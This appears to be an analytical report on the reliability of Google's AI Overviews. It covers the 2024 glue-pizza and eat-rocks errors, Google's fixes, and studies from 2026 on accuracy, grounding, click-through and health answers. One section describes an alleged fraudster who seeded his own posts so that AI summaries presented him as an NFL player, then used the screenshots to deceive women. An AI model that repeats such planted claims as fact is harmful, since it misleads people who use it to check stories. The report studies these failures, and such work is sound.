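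Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president for search, announced the launch of AI Overviews in *Generative AI in Search* (2024). She expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within the week and more than a billion by the end of the year. Her main selling point was that people who had no time to piece information together could leave that to Google, which would "take care of the legwork". Reid also said that links inside overviews attracted more clicks than ordinary listings of the same pages, so she was not telling anyone to stop at the summary. Still, it's hard to advertise a service that does the legwork and also expect customers to repeat it.

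On 19 May, 9to5Google (2024) wrote that overviews seemed less common than they had been during the trial. People had not yet started mocking them, so Google may have been cautious from the start about when to show one.

Mockery of AI Overviews began on 22 and 23 May 2024, the dates of two viral posts reproduced by Digital Trends. One showed Google recommending glue as a pizza ingredient, and the other showed its answer to a question about how many rocks to eat each day. A Google spokesperson called such answers "isolated examples", according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. In a longer excerpt quoted by OODA Loop, Google said the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* cites a report by The Verge that Google was removing some of the answers by hand.

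Reid published Google's full reply, *AI Overviews*, on the company blog on 30 May. She listed some of the "more than a dozen technical improvements" to the feature, several of which stopped overviews from appearing for certain kinds of query. She did not say how many fewer overviews people would see. The repairs were incomplete, since Fortune (2024) reported on 12 June that the glue advice "remains strong".

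### Which screenshots to believe

Some of the answers people shared that week were fake. Reid wrote that there were a very large number of faked screenshots, and that AI Overviews had never given the dangerous answers attributed to it about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Some of the press had already repeated the fakes with little or no caveat. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* included an alleged answer about depression.

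Only Google has complete records of what it showed, and it had an obvious interest in calling the worst examples fake. Reid suggested that anyone who doubted a screenshot run the search themselves. This was poor advice at the time, because Google was taking down real answers. AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* reports that the company spent days altering the results for queries that had gone viral. Someone who searched and found no overview could not tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had removed the answer.

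Cases are more reliable when a named person or a newsroom ran the search, or when Google admitted the mistake. The answers about glue, rocks and Barack Obama's religion each meet at least one of these conditions. Quartz reports that the technology site Gizmodo received the glue and Obama answers in its own searches. Fortune quotes an answer about rocks that Google gave a reporter, and Reid discussed the glue and rocks answers in her post.

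### Glue on pizza

Google's overview for the query "cheese not sticking to pizza" included a suggestion to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce".

The idea came from an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion site, by a user called Fucksmith. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced it and emphasized that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its content. The payment explains little, because anyone could read the comment on the open web and Google's software might well have found it without a contract.

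This was a forum joke that Google's system treated as advice. If Google had shown the thread as a ranked link, a searcher would have seen the word Reddit first, then opened a page with a rude username and other people's comments around the joke. Most people know that strangers on forums are sometimes kidding, and these details would have reminded them, though some might still have missed the joke. The overview presented the same suggestion as a cooking tip, in Google's own even tone.

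Digital Trends mentions that somebody made a glue pizza to prove a point. There is little sign that anyone else was tempted.

### One small rock per day

Someone asked how many rocks they should eat, and Google replied that geologists recommend at least one small rock a day. According to Fortune, a reporter who tried a similar query got an overview with the claim that "the right rocks" contain minerals that are important for health.

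In 2021, the satirical newspaper The Onion published an article headlined "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day", Information Age reports. Google's system treated the satire as fact, but it also had almost no good material to draw on for the query, a problem Reid called a "data void". Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked whether to eat rocks, and few websites had seriously considered the question.

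An ordinary ranked link might also have misled searchers. A link to The Onion would have immediately warned most American readers that the article was satire. But Reid explained that a company selling geological software had republished the article on its own site, and that Google's overview linked to that copy. Someone scanning the ordinary results might therefore have seen geologists' dietary advice under a geology firm's address, which would have made it seem more credible than it was. Republication had removed some of the context before Google's model was involved. Anyone who opened the page would still have had the whole article, with its jokes, and would probably have realized it was satire.

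Reid said, apparently as a partial defence, that the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that dealt with the question. Her description was accurate, but the answer was false even though it was based on a source. It also satisfied Google's rule, which she repeated in the same post, that overviews should show only information "backed up by top web results".

### A book about a false theory

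Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims have been president of the United States. The answer was, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian, and the claim that he is Muslim is an old conspiracy theory.

Mitchell told the Associated Press that the overview cited a chapter in an academic book by historians (AP, in Newsday). The chapter did not make the claim and referred to the theory only as false (AP, in Barrie 360).

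Here Google's system found a good source but misinterpreted it. The chapter would have been an excellent result as a ranked link, because a reader wondering about Obama's religion could have opened it and learned where the rumour came from. An extract under the link might have cut the sentence badly, as happened to Colin O'Kroley, but the title of a scholarly book would have appeared above it.

In one respect this case is the most worrying, because the citation made the answer look more credible. Readers reasonably trust a historian's book more than a forum post, and few would look up a chapter to confirm one sentence.

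 Readers reasonably trust a historian's book more than a forum post, and few would look up a chapter to confirm one sentence.

### What the summaries lost

Writers often rely on context, such as the site's name, the headline or the previous paragraph, to show that they are joking or reporting someone else's belief. A model that extracts only the claim can lose that context. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* (2024), software developer Simon Willison blamed the models themselves. He considers gullibility a basic trait of every large language model.

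The AOL article argues that the errors came more from Google's system relying on sources no human would endorse than from hallucination. That fits the glue and rocks answers but not the Obama answer, for which a careful person would have picked the same book and read it correctly. Choosing better sources would therefore have prevented only some of these errors.

AI Overviews come with links, so a reader could often find the missing context by clicking one. But as with a featured snippet, the reader already has an answer and must look for reasons to doubt it.

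### Google's explanation

Reid gave three usual causes of wrong overviews: Google's systems misinterpreted the query, misinterpreted a nuance of language on a web page, or had little good information to work with. She added that other search features face the same difficulties. The snippet about Roman sundials is an example.

Reid's post makes two claims about how often overviews fail, and neither is an error rate. The first is that Google's tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets. She gave no percentage and did not describe the tests. Even if she was right, the two features could mislead people on different questions. Hu and colleagues later found that when both appeared on pregnancy and baby-care searches, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

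Google's comparison used quoted answers as the standard for accuracy, and Reid did not suggest that answers Google wrote itself should be more accurate.

Her second figure was a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Google was counting overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so this is not an error rate. A false statement about history could break none of those rules and go uncounted. Because the figure is based on unique queries, a bad answer to a popular question also counts no more than a bad answer to a question that one person asked.

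The changes Reid described fit some of the errors better than others:

| Answer | What went wrong | Closest change in Reid's post |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Satire taken for fact, with little else to draw on | Better detection of nonsensical queries; less satire and humour |
| Glue | A forum joke taken for advice | Less user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice |
| Obama | A good source misread | Only general improvements to algorithms, and removal of answers that break policy |

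Google dealt with the first two mainly by restricting which queries the model answered and which pages it used. This repair was sensible and probably quick, but it does not help the model recognise jokes on the pages it still uses. Reid published only a sample of the changes, so Google may have done more about misreading than she mentioned.

She also wrote that Google aims not to show overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". Google had further restricted when overviews appear for health topics. Both policies suggest that Google trusted the feature less on some subjects and accepted a duty to hold back where mistakes mattered more.

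The post is mixed on responsibility. Reid acknowledged that people trust Google to provide accurate information, said the company holds itself to a high standard, and admitted that some inaccurate overviews "certainly did show up", but she did not apologise. She also pointed to people who faked results, strange searches that seemed designed to produce errors, trolls on forums and gaps in what the web offers.

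Google's defense is partly fair. A company can't test every question that millions of people will invent, and it is strange to fault a search engine over a query about eating rocks. The data void is a weaker excuse. When Google lists links, a searcher can see that the results are thin or odd, but an overview built on one satirical article can sound as confident as one built on fifty medical pages. Google controls whether an overview appears, and since 2022 it had been able to tell searchers when there weren't many great results.

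### "That's not me, that's Google"

The GZERO Media article also reported an overview claiming that dogs have played in the National Football League (NFL), which probably few people would believe. Willison had heard that AI companies use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. Most of the errors of May 2024 were of this kind. Believable errors can do more damage, though they attract less mockery.

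In August 2026, federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, and an 18-year-old associate with wire fraud and conspiracy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), the two took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. Love allegedly met most of them through dating apps and often claimed to play for the NFL's San Francisco 49ers. By September another 35 women had come forward, and the FBI was still checking their claims. CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that a grand jury has since indicted Love for wire fraud conspiracy. The law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove him guilty.

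The Los Angeles Times' *FBI case widens against man who posed as an NFL player* (2026) describes a screenshot Daejon Love posted on Instagram of an AI Overview that began, "Daejon Love is a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers". Love then turned the camera on himself and said, "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google." The newspaper reports that he also showed alleged victims screenshots of false AI summaries to win their trust.

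Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, quotes a court document in which investigators attribute the false results to Love's own social media posts. If the allegations are true, a woman reading his Instagram page would have seen that he was making the claims about himself. The overview repeated them in the third person, and she had no reason to suspect Google, so the claims appeared to have a second source.

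The court document adds that some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up, and that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Defenders of AI summaries ask readers to check, and these women did, but the search they used to check Love's story repeated it.

Ranked links might not have protected the women. Doug Olson, the FBI agent in charge in Portland, said Love had put out enough material to be "the first thing that came up on people's page", with several other results to back it up, according to Complex's *35 More Women Come Forward in Fraud Case Against Fake 49ers Player*. A list of links would at least have shown where the claims came from, and a wary reader might have noticed that many led back to Love's own accounts. The prosecutors' press release does not mention AI, and nobody has established how many women saw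 an AI overview or sent money because of one.

The Los Angeles Times does not date the screenshot, but if Love took it after Google's repairs of May 2024, those repairs left an obvious gap. Reid had promised to limit user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice, but a statement about a man's job isn't advice. If a jury finds that Love committed fraud, he would bear most of the blame. But Google had known since the glue and rocks errors that its summaries could present a stranger's post as fact, and it could easily have foreseen that someone would write such a post on purpose.

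## How often AI Overviews are wrong, and how often readers check

Reid gave no error rate when she explained a few famous mistakes in AI Overviews, and we can't estimate one from those mistakes alone. In 2026 two groups outside Google produced figures. Oumi, a startup that builds AI models, tested whether overviews answered questions correctly, and Xu and colleagues tested whether the cited pages supported the overviews' claims.

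### The Oumi test

Oumi tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times, which had come across HallOumi, Oumi's model that looks for claims a given text does not support. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches in two rounds. Gemini 2 powered the overviews in the October 2025 round, and Google had upgraded to Gemini 3 by the February 2026 round.

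The procedure had four steps:

1. Software typed a question into Google. If an overview appeared, the software saved a screenshot and the links.
2. Other software turned the screenshot into text and fetched the exact passages that the links pointed to.
3. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged whether the overview contained the right answer.
4. HallOumi++, an unreleased version of Oumi's own model, judged whether the passages supported each claim.

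In October 85% of the overviews were correct, and in February 91%, which leaves the 9% error rate cited in press reports. The Decoder adds that the linked sources failed to verify 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. Oumi reports that 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported. That means another 52% were correct but not fully supported, or about 57% of the correct answers, which matches The Decoder's figure apart from rounding.

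Oumi checked only the answer to the question asked. If the question was about the year of a treaty, an overview that gave the right year but named the wrong signatory would count as correct. The share of overviews containing any mistake could therefore be well above 9%.

The 56% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single unsupported remark is enough to put a correct overview in this group, even if a link confirms the answer itself. The New York Times passage reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* accurately describes such responses as "ungrounded" because the linked websites "did not completely support" them. But The Decoder's wording suggests that readers could not confirm the answers at all, which Oumi did not measure.

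Still, by the press figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% between the rounds, even though the newer model was more accurate overall. Readers therefore got fewer correct answers that they could check completely.

### Google's objections

Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson said that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a set it made by fact-checking about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions.

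Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two question sets are within about 3% of each other. This mostly answers the complaint about wrong official answers, although a three-point difference matters when the total error rate is 9%. It doesn't address the complaint about realism, but neither does Google's alternative, because it draws on the same questions.

That complaint seems right. OpenAI chose hard questions for SimpleQA, and most everyday searches are probably easier, so Google's usual error rate may be lower than 9%. But every SimpleQA question has a settled answer, so the test doesn't measure how Google handles questions with a false premise or no good sources, which caused so much trouble in 2024.

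A language model may also be unreliable at grading another. Oumi had people check HallOumi's judgements on 25 accurate overviews, and they found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Oumi also acknowledges that it cannot know exactly which text Google gave Gemini, so some claims may come from parts of a page that the links did not point to. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it had a commercial interest in finding unsupported claims.

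### Xu and colleagues: one claim in nine

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches that Google publishes for the United States in 19 categories and ran them from a fresh browser in Virginia. Sport made up 51.4% of the queries and health only 0.5%. The sample is good for studying what large numbers of people suddenly want to know, but it doesn't represent everyday searches well.

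Overviews appeared on 84.3% of queries beginning with "how" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who". They were more common for science (39.9%) than for politics (7.5%).

A second study, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used different queries and got very different rates. It found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries, 8.1% of trending queries and 93.8% of political ones. The low rate for trending queries supports the suspicion that Xu and colleagues' overall rate was low because of their sample. The gap on politics shows why none of these percentages should be quoted without saying which queries produced it.

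To test grounding, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 each. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Of the rest:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%.
- The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

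One overview contradicted its source by describing Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, as orbiting the Moon. According to the source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Few readers would notice this mistake, and it is probably more typical than the advice to put glue on pizza.

Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The larger problem was the source text Grok was given. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim based on a YouTube video could look unsupported. If every doubtful claim in overviews that cite such sites were supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. In weather searches, the forecast had often changed by the time the crawler fetched the cited page. The 11% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

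Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using ratings of news sites by experts and members of the public. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732 and the ordinary first-page results 0.611, partly because half of the first-page results came from social media and other sites with little editorial control. But when the researchers compared overviews with only the first link for the same query, the link scored slightly higher, at 0.777 against 0.740 for the overview's sources. This comparison seems more relevant because people mostly look at the top links. Better sources also did not reliably lead to better-supported claims.

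### Why the figures differ

Oumi's 56% is a share of answers and Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of claims, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches, half about sport |
| Text used to check claims | Passages that the links pointed to | Full text of cited pages |
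| Grader for support | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39%, counting only correct ones | 41.9% |

Even a small failure rate per claim can leave many answers with at least one unsupported claim. If each claim had an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an overview with 12 claims would be fully supported only about a quarter of the time. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported. The share is higher because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. The two studies' results for whole answers are surprisingly close.

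The gap is still threefold when measured by claim. Oumi's method should find less support because a passage contains less than the full page. Google may also have fewer good pages to cite for obscure questions, and one grader may be stricter than the other. Nobody appears to have run both graders on the same overviews, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters.

Only Oumi's 9% measures accuracy. Xu and colleagues' 11% measures grounding.

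### What a 9% error rate means

Suppose Google shows a million overviews in response to questions like Oumi's. At a 9% error rate, 90,000 would be wrong and 910,000 correct. About 510,000 of the correct ones would contain something their links don't fully support, leaving roughly 400,000 that are both correct and fully supported.

Extrapolating from a million answers to all of Google is much less certain. Search Engine Land starts from Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and concludes that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. A 9% error rate would mean 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour, but only if every search produced an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a maximum of 225 billion a year, which matches the result if half of searches produce one. If 13.7%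 do, the figure from Xu and colleagues, the total would be about 62 billion. All these estimates apply an error rate for hard questions to ordinary searches, such as those for football scores or shoe shops.

Google's count of 2.5 billion monthly users includes each person once, whether they saw one overview that month or three hundred, so it can't show how many answers were wrong. At a 9% error rate, there would be 225 million wrong answers a month if each user saw exactly one overview, and 6.75 billion if the average user saw 30. The share of users who got a wrong answer could also be much higher than 9%. If errors occurred at random, a person who saw 30 overviews would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

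### Are ranked links any better?

Readers also got wrong answers from ranked links, so to judge an error rate of 9%, we need to know how often the same people would have failed to find the right answer that way. Nobody seems to have published that measurement for Google.

Grossman and colleagues compared sources instead of answers. On average, only 18% of the pages listed by either the overview or the ordinary results for the same query appeared in both. Ordinary results leaned more towards popular, educational and government websites. That is a point in favour of links, but readers may still not find the right sentence on a good website. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of health answers, also compares the pages cited in overviews with the ordinary results.

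*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right test. The study put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs to three search engines and compared the engines' AI summaries with the answers of a simulated reader. This reader went down the results and accepted the first page that gave a definite yes or no.

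When they got a definite answer, both methods were right about 74% or 75% of the time. The links did better when the researchers counted a failure to answer as an error:

| Search engine | Right answers from links | Right answers from AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Bing China | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Sogou | 61.6% | 56.3% |

It's debatable whether a non-answer should count as an error, since a reader who learns that the evidence is unclear has not been misled and may keep looking. The imaginary reader is also unusually gullible, while a real one might skip the pet blog and open the veterinary charity's page. Language models did most of the grading, and the study did not test Google. The study therefore gives little reason to think links were more accurate when they gave an answer, and it doesn't show whether a sensible person would do better with them.

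Both methods were less accurate when the correct answer was no, as it is for "Can dogs eat grapes?" The reader of links correctly answered more than 88% of questions whose answer was yes, but only 32% to 45% of those whose answer was no. For AI summaries, the figures were above 82% and below 60%.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 participants one of three medical questions that systematic reviews had answered, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Some participants saw ten links, others saw the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, and a third group also had a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources. The researchers had set up the overview to give the wrong answer to anyone who asked the question directly.

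Of the participants shown the false overview, 43.2% answered correctly, compared with 65.9% of those shown links alone. The two groups were about equally confident. Only 64.2% of the overview group opened any search result, compared with 85.2% of the links-only group.

The experiment used a deliberately wrong overview, so it measures the harm a bad answer can do, not how good overviews are on average. If wrong overviews are rare, the benefit of correct ones can outweigh that harm. Suppose 9% of overviews were wrong and, as in the experiment, 43.2% of readers shown a wrong one still got the right answer. Readers would do better overall than with links if more than about 68% of those shown a correct overview got the right answer, which seems achievable. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines results from different questions, but it suggests that overviews could make readers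 better informed on average while badly misleading some of them.

### How often readers check

The checking rate is the share of readers who open a source to verify a direct answer. Nobody can observe it directly, because click data don't show why a reader opened a source. But it can't be higher than the share of readers who click on a source.

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, an American research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. In April it repeated their 68,879 Google searches, and 12,593 of them produced an AI summary.

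| What the user did next | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Even if all those clicks were attempts to verify the summary, people checked it through links on the page in only about 9% of visits. If readers click on cited sources just as rarely when an overview is wrong, about 900 of the 90,000 wrong answers in the example above would lead to such a click.

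PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* quotes Google's complaint about "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Some of the criticism is fair. Pew ran the searches again weeks later, so a summary it recorded may not have appeared in the original search. It also collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it could have missed clicks on the others. Summaries also tend to appear for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway.

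In a randomised experiment reported by Search Engine Journal, removing overviews from some queries raised clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not change user satisfaction. Xu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same work, by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, for a 38% fall in clicks when overviews are present. The two claims are not equivalent, because if removing overviews raises clicks by 38%, adding them lowers clicks by about 28%. Either way, overviews themselves reduce clicks, so the difference Pew found is probably not just a matter of which questions people asked. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because a reader who accepts a wrong answer may still be satisfied.

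More recent click data are mixed. In the United States, the share of desktop searches that ended without a click fell from 24.5% in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026, while clicks on ordinary results rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, according to figures from the analytics firm Datos in Practical Ecommerce's *More Links Are Coming to AI Overviews*. These figures include searches without overviews, so they don't show that more people checked the overviews they saw. Search Engine Roundtable's November roundup lists a study that found a click-through rate of 0.9% for AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to Pew's 1%.

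People also check AI answers in ways that click counts don't include. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people who use AI tools describe running a separate search, comparing other websites or asking someone they know. One says they often check the links "for a consequential task". Some users in Pew's data who searched again or went to another site may have been checking the AI answer. But people may exaggerate how careful they are. Another participant in the 2026 study complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." Google warns under its AI answers that they may include mistakes.

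### Where Google puts the links

How much checking people do also depends on how easy it is. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) reports favorably on five changes Google announced in May 2026 to the links in its AI answers. One change places links beside the text they support instead of grouping them at the bottom, which should help readers verify a particular claim.

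Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported in November that the first link within the text of an AI Overview appeared in the first third only about 50% of the time, down from more than 75%. In about half of overviews, then, a reader who stops after the first third will not reach a link in the text.

Overviews that expand automatically also push the ordinary results down. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026), a Google spokesperson said in August that overviews expand this way where Google's systems determine it is most useful for people. This may well help readers who want a longer answer, but it also means scrolling further to check that answer against another source.

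The missing "AI Overview" labels that Search Engine Roundtable reported that autumn could matter more than the position of a link, because readers who don't know that a language model wrote the answer have less reason to look for a source. In the same roundup, Search Engine Roundtable asked whether Google was testing overviews without citation cards, the boxes that display the sources. If Google adopted that design, readers would have to rely more on the links within the text, which are appearing later in the overviews.

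## Health questions: where a wrong answer costs most

An average error rate gives the same weight to a wrong football score and wrong advice about cancer. In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation of AI Overviews on health topics. Some of the answers it found could have done serious harm.

### The Guardian's investigation

In the most alarming example, an overview told patients with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase a patient's risk of dying from the disease. It would also have sounded sensible, since doctors tell many other people to cut down on fat.

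Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) summarises several other findings. Google listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it isn't. The charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice". The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries from different sources, so one patient might get a good answer and another a bad one.

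The most discussed example was milder. A search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned a list of numbers not adjusted for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said readers could easily miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test. The overviews also failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, as she explained in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. A patient reassured by the numbers might skip a follow-up appointment.

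Digital Watch Observatory's *Concerns raised over Google AI Overviews and health advice* cites multiple cases of inaccurate medical advice. A newspaper that goes looking for bad answers can show how bad they are, but not how common.

### What Google removed and what it defended

Google then stopped showing overviews for the liver question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Reporters still got one when they typed "lft reference range", using the common abbreviation for liver function test. Google told the Guardian it was reviewing the new examples. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* cites a later check by the technology site TechCrunch, which found no overviews but noted that Google still offered to answer in AI Mode. The top result was often the Guardian's article about the removal, which was probably more useful to a worried patient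 than the list of numbers.

Google left overviews in place for other medical topics, including cancer and mental health. It told the Guardian that these linked to well-known and reputable sources (Mathur, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*).

Google's main defence was that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and concluded that "in many instances" the answers were "not inaccurate" and were supported by good websites. Google also said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, a comparison Reid had made in 2024 without giving a figure.

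"In many instances" means the information may have been wrong in others. The defence also doesn't address Hebditch's point. A seriously ill reader could conclude that nothing was the matter even if every number in the liver overview were correct and it linked to a good hospital's website.

When Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* tested whether to trust AI Overviews on health, the overview cited the Guardian's investigation.

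### 3,611 questions from HealthBench

*Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit by Northwestern University researchers, gives much broader evidence. It took its questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The researchers kept 3,611 that were in English and concerned a health problem. For each one, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid, and assigned points to each item. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the drug warfarin after a missed one.

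The researchers sent the questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. Google had said in 2024 that it was restricting overviews on health, but those restrictions affected very few of these questions.

The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages among the top five ordinary results, even though overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, while commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline made up a larger share of the citations than of the ordinary results. Software also scored the pages on six signs of credibility, such as a visible date or an identifiable expert, and the overviews' sources did worse than the ordinary results on four.

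These differences were small. The largest was in whether a credentialed person or a public or academic institution was responsible for the page, where the overviews' sources averaged 0.59 and the ordinary results 0.64. Xu and colleagues had found the overviews' sources more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but they rated entire websites, and their searches were mostly about other subjects.

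The researchers tested grounding with the public version of HallOumi. They could test only about half of the overviews' statements, because the rest had no citation, made no factual claim or cited pages that the software couldn't read. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it tested.

Two people then judged 100 statements themselves and found HallOumi too strict. It accepted only 76.1% of the statements they considered supported, and it rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. A standard formula uses these two rates to estimate how many statements the human judges would have accepted in the whole sample:

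(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

About 56.7% of the testable statements had support. The 95% confidence interval is wide (45.3% to 68.6%) because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, but their questions were simpler and they used a different grader. The Northwestern researchers also checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, so a statement failed if its support was on a page linked elsewhere in the overview.

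### The errors that a general check missed

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. Some lists included a general requirement that the answer contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the 861 overviews graded on this passed.

For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. One such error would be to recommend blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The researchers report that 28% of overviews that had passed the general check still contained a specific error.

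The likely explanation is that an error is much easier to find when somebody has described it. In the general check, GPT-4.1 had to notice the error without help, and a blood test every two weeks sounds responsible to anyone who doesn't know how quickly the drug becomes dangerous. Most patients also read an overview without a physician's list of what to look for. This is a good reason to be wary of any company's claim that its answers are nearly always factual, unless the company explains what its reviewers were looking for.

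The 22.2% figure corresponds to about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. It is not an error rate for all health overviews, because physicians probably named specific mistakes where they expected an answer to go wrong. The other overviews may contain errors that nobody had predicted.

The overviews did well at recognising emergencies. Of their answers to 413 questions that tested this, 94.9% referred people to care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

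Overall, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Their length may partly explain the low score, because the physicians wrote their lists for chatbots, whose replies are usually longer, and longer overviews tended to score slightly higher. The questions were also unlike ordinary searches. They averaged about 44 words, and many consisted of several turns of a conversation joined together. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness hardly changed (39.6% against 39.3%). But few people type 40 words into Google, so the audit is weaker evidence about searches like "lft reference range".

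Automated grading is another weakness, although GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. The most important weakness is that nobody graded the ordinary search results against the same lists, so we don't know whether a patient would have learned more from the top link than from the AI summary.

### When an omission makes an answer inaccurate

The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Many of the physicians' accuracy criteria described something the answer should include, so an overview could lose accuracy points without containing any false statements.

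Google's clinicians seem to have used a narrower idea of accuracy than the physicians did when they defended the liver overviews. The physicians' idea is better suited to health questions. Most people who look up the normal range for a liver test probably have a result and want to know whether to worry. A list of numbers suggests that anyone within the range can relax, which is false for some people with serious liver disease, even if every number is right. Google's snippet about Snoopy and Lincoln had the same fault.

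One could object that no short answer would ever count as accurate, because every summary leaves things out. The low completeness score shows that this is a real problem. The overviews averaged 283 words, and a physician can easily have more than that to say about a patient.

A workable rule is that an omission makes an answer inaccurate if the missing fact would change what a sensible reader does next. The liver overview therefore needed a warning about normal results, but not an explanation of how a laboratory measures enzymes. Some cases will be borderline, as they are for doctors deciding what a patient has to hear in a ten-minute appointment.

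### What a reader learns by checking the links

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, well-grounded overviews were no more accurate than others. The correlation between grounding and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for the others.

The audit can't show why. Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, Google's system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, or the cited pages may be out of date.

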